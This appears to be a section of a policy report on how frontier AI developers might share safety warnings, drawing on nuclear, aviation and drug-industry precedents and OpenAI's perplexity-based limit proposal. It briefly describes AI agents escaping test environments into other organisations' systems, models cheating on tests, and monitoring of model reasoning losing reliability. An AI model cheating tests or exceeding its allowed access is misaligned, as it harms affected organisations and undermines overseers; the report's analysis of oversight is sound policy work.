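Under Singapore's proposal, countries would share information with one another. On 28 October Wong told a meeting of leaders that interested countries should start a small pilot for reporting AI incidents. They would first agree on common categories of incident and on what to share, and then work out how to exchange it securely. He cited aviation as his model.

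Most of what governments know about the safety of frontier models comes from the developers. Wong pointed out that governments, businesses and other organisations that use the models also run into serious failures. His trial scheme could collect their accounts without the developers' permission, much as NASA collects reports directly from pilots. What rival developers learned from these accounts would depend on what the governments published.

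In November a declaration led by France promised more. The governments that signed it included Canada, Japan, Norway and the Netherlands, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. They committed to more information sharing and to "early warning systems" for "serious cyber and AI control incidents", according to Global News. They also planned a public collection of non-sensitive risk assessments in a standard format, so that readers could compare models.

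Of the government initiatives, the early warnings come closest to passing safety data between competitors, because rival developers signed the same declaration. But it is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX, does not set up an exchange of safety information between them. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which appears to describe the same document under another name, lists four commitments: internal controls to monitor models, a team to run those controls, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board.

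In December the companies and the government set dates, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. By 31 December 2026 each company was to form its team, hire its auditor and announce a process for keeping models from entering digital systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for the controls were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aimed to have their board committees meet by then.

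These controls address the failures of the summer more directly than any of the sharing schemes do. The accord is voluntary, although the Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company for breaking a public promise. Each auditor answers to the company that hired it, and the four commitments don't require a company that finds a weakness in its own controls to warn the other five.

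## Where the comparison with frontier AI fails

AI developers' channels for sharing safety information are new and incomplete. Several writers think the older industries show how to improve them, and most of these writers look to nuclear power.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) uses lessons from aviation and nuclear power to make recommendations for national regulators and for industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. It argues that voluntary programmes can play an important part in making AI safer, because frontier developers have the expertise and resources to deal with new risks. But it draws on two industries in which such programmes have a good reputation, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme would have been a harder test.

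David Victor, the INPO adviser who wrote in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026, thinks the division of regulatory work between INPO and the government carries over to frontier AI. INPO learns about new risks and teaches firms to avoid them, and leaves the government to impose rules and punish firms that break them. Victor credits INPO's success to the industry's own experts, since reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. He would start with the big American developers, which are few enough for a small consortium to cover most of the frontier market.

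In October, Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* called the largest AI firms "hostages of one another", almost the phrase that INPO's founding chairman had used. He means partly the same thing, since he warns that AI companies could lose their credibility and face legal consequences if one of them causes serious harm. But he also thinks that if one firm pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. No utility had to run its reactors carelessly because a neighbour did. AI developers therefore have a reason to warn one another, because they share a reputation, but the race also gives them a reason to keep quiet.

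### Competing for the same customers

When INPO began in 1979, most American utilities had regional monopolies. A household in Philadelphia could not buy electricity from a company in Ohio, so a Pennsylvania utility lost no customers by telling an Ohio plant about a faulty valve. AI developers, by contrast, sell similar products to the same people and businesses.

Thomas (2026), a law student at Harvard, argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a developer that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may lose the investors who would have paid for its next model. Thomas cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee because it saw little sense in binding itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Victor thinks competition would also leave any industry-wide scheme vulnerable to firms that are slow to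 act.

But airlines and drug companies compete for customers too, and they share safety information. American reactors whose owners began selling power at market prices stayed in INPO, and Hausman found no sign that they became less safe. Thomas's examples are also mostly about testing, which delays a release, whereas telling rivals about a fault in a test environment takes much less time.

The reactor owners all sold the same electricity, and airlines buy their planes from the same few manufacturers. Neither group competes mainly over the technology its safety reports describe. The drug companies in eTOX did compete over the compounds in their reports, and they withheld a quarter of the chemical structures. Companies' willingness to share depends less on whether they compete for customers than on whether their reports would help a rival win them.

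### Warnings that help a rival

An AI safety finding can reveal information that helps competitors. Suppose a developer discovers that a new training method makes its models much better at long tasks but also more likely to cheat on tests. Rivals can't act on the warning unless they know which method it concerns, and that also tells them how to build a better model.

In the invented example used for the payoff model at the start of this reference, a firm shared safety information in a pool with nine others that was closed to non-contributors. It gained $11m for each of the nine and lost $30m through exposure to lawsuits and bad press, for a net gain of $69m. The example assumed that *g*, the competitive harm per rival informed, was zero. If *g* is $15m, informing nine rivals costs the firm $135m, and the $69m gain becomes a $66m loss.

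The firm breaks even when

*g* = (*s* + *x*)*V* − *c* / (*n* − 1)

which here is $11m − $3.3m, or about $7.7m per rival. The figure is lower in a smaller industry. Only six companies take part in the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, and with six firms instead of ten the break-even point falls to $5m, because the firm receives five reports instead of nine in return for the same exposure.

Competitive harm also makes it harder to start a pool. When *g* is zero, three existing members are enough to make joining worthwhile. When *g* is $5m, each member is worth only $6m to a newcomer, so joining is worthwhile only if the pool already has more than five. When *g* is above $11m, each extra member makes joining less attractive.

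Legal protection can't remove the competitive loss from sharing. Even if immunity and confidentiality cut the cost of exposure to zero, a firm that lost $15m per rival would still be $36m worse off for sharing. In aviation, by contrast, pilots mainly feared punishment, and the FAA and NASA could remove most of that fear.

The sum leaves out a benefit to AI developers. A firm in the pool also reads its rivals' reports, and may learn as much about their methods as they learn about its own. If the nine other reports each brought it a competitive gain of $15m, these gains would cancel its losses and it would be $69m ahead again. But gains and losses balance only among firms at a similar level. The leading developer has the most to reveal and the least to learn, so it has the strongest reason to withhold its warnings. Those warnings would also be the most valuable, because it will probably meet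 new hazards first.

Developers can lower *g* by reporting on their precautions instead of their models. For example, Anthropic's agents entered other organisations' systems during misconfigured tests, and a rival could check its own test settings without learning how Anthropic trains its models. Many of the incidents of summer 2026 were of this kind. Sharing is harder when the cause lies in the training method itself, and the drug industry's solutions work poorly in these cases. Companies in eTOX shared mostly old reports, but a warning about a training method would be little use after several years.

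Inspections raise the same difficulty. INPO's teams include specialists on loan from rival utilities. Victor expects AI companies to refuse to lend their key staff, because the companies need these people and because intellectual property might leave with them. He would instead hire engineers who worry about AI and pay them well enough to stay. That might work for a few years, but *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the expertise needed to assess frontier models comes from building them. If so, permanent inspectors would gradually fall behind the people they inspect. Regularly recruiting new inspectors from the developers would help, though each would bring some of their former employer's secrets.

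### Deciding what counts as a near miss

Federal rules define which events US nuclear plants must report, and INPO's reviewers had a one-page list of criteria for deciding which of them were significant. AI developers have no agreed equivalent. If an agent tries to open a forbidden website and a filter stops it, one developer might record a near miss and another might record that its filter worked. A third might record nothing, because its agents do this hundreds of times a day.

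Thomas sees this as a problem for proposals to make developers pay damages for near misses. Legislators or judges would have to define the term, and their definition could soon be out of date.

Barkett and colleagues give a more worrying reason to care about definitions, which is the normalization of deviance. This is the process by which an organisation comes to treat breaches of its safety standards as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. The term comes from research on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had recorded damage to the rubber seals on the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. Each safe landing seemed to confirm that the damage was acceptable, and eventually anyone who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

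NASA had mature procedures and still drifted away from them. AI developers write their own standards, with little operating experience to base them on, and check their own compliance. A developer could stop treating a type of misbehaviour as a warning without breaking any rule, because no outside rule requires it to treat that misbehaviour as one.

Aviation's history suggests that people can start sharing safety information before they agree on definitions. NASA has never needed a strict definition of a near miss, because pilots decide what is worth reporting and analysts sort the reports. In 2026, the NTSB was still asking the FAA for an objective definition of a close encounter between aircraft. Without one, the danger near Washington was easier to miss, but pilots could still describe it.

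INPO was screening events less than three years after it was founded, using criteria that were also new. One criterion covered events that were harmless at the time but could have been serious, and another covered errors that came from misunderstanding the plant. Both would suit AI. The first would cover an agent that slips out of a test environment and does nothing further, and the second would cover a developer's discovery that it had misunderstood how its agents communicate.

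Penalties for hiding near misses require a definition of a near miss, because nobody can fine a developer or exclude it from a pool without first establishing that it had one. Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault system modelled on NASA's, which avoids this problem by relying on people who want to report.

### Without a licence or an insurer

The NRC can close a reactor, and a utility that INPO suspended might lose the insurance it needs to keep operating. A frontier developer in the United States does not need a licence to train a model, so no agency can revoke one. It also does not need a particular insurer's approval to stay in business.

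Insurance might not be enough even if the law required it. Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500m, less than the $750m to $2bn of cover on a single airliner. Developers would also give too little weight to the risk of a catastrophe, because the damages would exceed everything they own and they couldn't pay the rest. In the payoff model this lowers *V*, the amount a firm saves by hearing about a hazard, since the firm counts only the losses it would bear itself.

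Cyber insurance is a more encouraging precedent. After decades of failure, insurers have recently reduced their customers' risk, mostly by making them adopt old practices such as installing software updates promptly. Thomas concludes that insurers can eliminate the worst practices but will not find the best ones for a new technology.

His solution is to give an industry body legal powers. Like Hassabis, he takes FINRA, the American brokers' body, as his model. Under his proposal:

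1. Congress creates a supervising agency and requires every AI company above a certain size to join an industry body. The size could depend on computing power, revenue or research spending.
2. The agency recognises the Frontier Model Forum as that body. Every member has a seat on its board, alongside independent directors whom the agency must approve.
3. The Forum writes the rules, and the agency can reject them. Small changes, such as an updated test, take effect at once, and the agency has a period in which to reverse them.
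4. A developer that breaks the rules faces a fine, the suspension of its model or, in extreme cases, a ban on operating.

For example, a model that scored above a set level on a test of biological risk would have to pass further tests before release. If its developer released it anyway, the Forum could suspend the developer.

Thomas's plan to let the Forum suspend models would supply the consequences that AI's voluntary bodies lack, but it might also make developers less candid. The FAA learned in 1975 that pilots hesitate to report their mistakes to the agency that can ground them, so it handed their reports to NASA. Victor praises INPO for keeping the collection of safety reports separate from punishment, whereas Thomas would give both jobs to the Forum. A developer would then be reporting a near miss to the body that could suspend its model. The plan would therefore need a separate reporting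 channel, with a promise that the Forum could not use what it learned there to punish developers.

The plan also needs Congress. Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the government can no longer intervene credibly, whoever is president. The November 2026 midterm elections may have changed the odds a little. Democrats made sweeping gains and could bring tougher scrutiny, but President Trump opposes broad restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

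Besides regulators, large customers and suppliers of computing power might penalize AI developers that hide incidents, by jointly refusing to deal with them. Medical journals did something similar when they refused to publish unregistered trials, which worked because drug companies needed to publish. AI developers likewise need customers and computing power. But editors lost little by turning away an unregistered trial, while a customer that gave up the best model would hurt its own business. Some of the largest suppliers of computing power also build frontier models.

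### Developers outside the exchange

Every company with an operating nuclear plant in the United States joined INPO from the start. But SpaceXAI is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, and Chinese developers don't take part in the Forum's information exchange. No Forum member was among the organisations that drafted the Shared AI Findings Exchange, the proposed channel for near misses.

Sharing may not need every company at the start. In the payoff model, four firms that joined at once gained even though six stayed out. ASIAS, the airlines' data pool, began with seven airlines and grew to 45. Nuclear operators outside the United States organised only after Chernobyl, several years after INPO was founded. Victor recommends the same order for AI, with the big American firms first and other countries later. He also warns against waiting, because more companies may reach the frontier and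 each will bring its own ideas and risks.

When some developers stay out of the pool, members miss the outsiders' reports, and an accident at an outsider can still damage every member's reputation. The members' own exchange remains useful, because a developer that learns how a rival's test environment failed can repair its own, whether or not SpaceXAI joins.

### Lessons that go out of date

A 1979 warning about a relief valve remained useful for decades, because reactors change slowly and Babcock & Wilcox had sold the same kind of valve to several plants. AI models change much faster. Thomas writes that rules written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, and he expects the gap between technology and law to widen. By the time OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models, OpenAI had already released a newer one, GPT-5.

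Older industries were not always quick either. Dealing with the collision alarms at Denver took a decade, and in that time AI went through several generations of models. Barkett and colleagues note that Boeing had five decades of experience with its 737 when software faults caused two crashes of the 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, while no frontier developer is much more than a decade old. They conclude that each new generation of models needs its own evidence of safety. A long record of safe releases is weak evidence that a model with new abilities is safe.

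But lessons about people and procedures last longer than lessons about particular models. Lochbaum observed that very few nuclear event reports describe anything new. Similarly, cyber insurers made most of their progress through measures that security experts had recommended for years. Old lessons about limiting an agent's access, checking a test network before use and reading the logs would still have been useful in summer 2026.

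A quick exchange could also keep up with some newer hazards. About three months passed between Anthropic's first faulty tests and the attack on Hugging Face, plenty of time to send a preliminary notice, even on INPO's network of the early 1980s.

### Sharing warnings and slowing down

The six differences make it harder to share safety information, but none makes it impossible. The older industries are a weaker precedent for an agreement to slow development, which many AI executives now want.

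In each industry, firms shared warnings and then decided for themselves what to do, unless a regulator stepped in. INPO's members never agreed to delay building reactors, and airlines that pooled their data did not agree to fly less. Drug companies announced their trials in public registries without postponing them. The NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down, and the other utilities kept running their reactors.

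These industries did not set out to share data on their progress. ASIAS removes airlines' names, and INPO forbids members to use its information for commercial advantage. MELLODDY encrypted what its ten drug companies contributed so that none could see another's discoveries. Trial registration is a partial exception, because it shows rivals something of a company's plans. But companies treated this as a drawback of registering, and nobody used the registry to agree on a limit on the pace of drug development.

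The incentives also differ. Members of a pool of safety reports can deny access to a firm that doesn't share its own, and in the payoff model this made the largest difference. AI firms that slow down can't exclude a firm that doesn't from the benefit, because a smaller chance of disaster helps everyone.

An invented example with two developers shows the problem. Each developer that pauses for a year lowers both developers' expected accident losses by $20m. If only one pauses, it also loses $50m of business to the other. The table gives the result for one developer, compared with neither pausing:

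| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | +$40m | −$30m |
| **Developer continues** | +$70m | $0 |

Each developer earns more by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue and neither gets the $40m. One can punish the other only by resuming its own development, which ends the pause.

A pause therefore needs more than an exchange of warnings does. Developers must be able to verify that their rivals have stopped, and those that haven't must face a penalty. A developer outside the agreement matters much more, because it can take the members' customers while they wait. An agreement that limits output is also more likely to violate antitrust law than an exchange of incident reports.

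Sharing safety information and slowing down together can also conflict. Developers have to discuss their release plans to agree on a slowdown, but they need to keep those plans out of discussions about their failures. If one organisation did both, its members would have reason to suspect that any warning was an attempt to hold them back.

### A limit measured across laboratories

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the most specific plan yet for developers to use one another's progress data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that rival developers adopt a common measure of model capability and agree on limits that none would cross until safety research caught up.

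The measure comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text and code. Perplexity measures how well it does this on material it has not seen. To calculate it, researchers take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the logarithms of these probabilities and reverse the sign. The result is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss:

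*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% would score about 0.77. Lower scores are better.

OpenAI published the scores of its own models on a fixed sample of its internal code. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 40% with GPT-4. Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared at scores below 0.8. After an upgrade to a model that scored about 0.76, OpenAI's researchers began to receive answers to long-standing mathematical questions one after another.

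Pachocki expects more abilities of this kind between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also warns that as soon as 2027, AI could discover improvements to pretraining faster than researchers learn to monitor the resulting models.

He proposes that developers commit to a first limit, with others to follow, based on perplexity and other measurements, and decide in advance what they must achieve before exceeding it. For example, they might need a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a developer reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, because he expects that method to become less reliable.

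Pachocki's limit is still only a proposal. The Straits Times reported that he did not set the first limit or a starting date. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that his essay announces no agreement with other companies, and that the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, not the cap he wants the industry to adopt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea.

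### What OpenAI gave away

Developers usually treat these scores as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

Outsiders took two days to estimate OpenAI's speed of progress from the scores, and rivals can make the same calculation. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the research organisation METR, fitted a trend to the scores, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A model would need about 2.7 years to go from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate,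 but less than five months at the new one.

Some of the acceleration may not be real. The researcher Toby Ord suspects a flaw in the measurement, and OpenAI admits its test sample is small, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts Ord's explanation but thinks it possible.

OpenAI had been moving towards this kind of openness for some months. In September it wrote that transparency about risks, incidents and safeguards was "necessary, but not sufficient", and that the public also needed to know how the most capable systems were developing. In an essay that month, Pachocki asked regulators to make developers publish their progress towards self-improving AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

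This reverses the older industries' practice. INPO and ASIAS protect members' commercial information so that members will talk about safety, whereas Pachocki wants developers to publish commercial information for safety's sake. The closest precedent is the drug trial registry, which required companies to reveal their plans to rivals. They accepted this because the rule applied to all of them on the same date and journals enforced it. OpenAI went first, with no assurance that others would follow. Eight days later, Mowshowitz was still calling on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores.

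Publishing the scores could also speed up the race. A developer that sees a rival improving seven times as fast as before may decide to spend more on its own next model. But developers that know nothing about one another's progress may assume their rivals are advancing quickly and hurry anyway. We can't tell from the scores alone which effect is larger, and the older industries offer little evidence because they did not publish scores like these.

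### Can rivals use the same yardstick?

Common limits require scores that mean the same thing at every company. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief said the laboratories' scores were not directly comparable. Two reasons are that companies test their models on different material and split text into tokens differently.

In a LessWrong post, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) explains that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. A limit of 0.70 per token would stop one company but not the other, although their models were equally good.

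OpenAI staff replied that it was not hard to adjust for this, and they are probably right, since dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same score. Differences in test material are harder to adjust for. A company can't share its test with rivals in advance, because they might train on it. A neutral body could keep a secret set of texts and run every company's model on it, much as MITRE holds data that airlines won't show one another. But the companies would have to give that body access to their unreleased base models (models that have only been pretrained), which they guard even more closely than their scores.

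A more basic weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki lists this among the metric's problems, because teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without improving its score. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time. Pachocki also mentions "other measurements", which could fix this, but he has not said which ones he means.

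In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman also objected that a company could easily make its score worse while hardly harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that a company could do this deliberately but thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

Stein-Perlman also argued that limiting finished models does little to slow research. Companies would keep discovering better methods while at the limit, and capabilities could then jump when the limit was lifted or somebody stole their work. He preferred to cap the computing power that companies use. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz favoured limiting perplexity instead, because much of the recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap on the amount would not restrict.

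Anyone imposing Pachocki's limits would also need a way to decide when to lift them. Stein-Perlman doubted that researchers yet know how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. The NRC had an easier task when it let Peach Bottom restart in 1989, because its inspectors already knew how a well-run reactor should operate.
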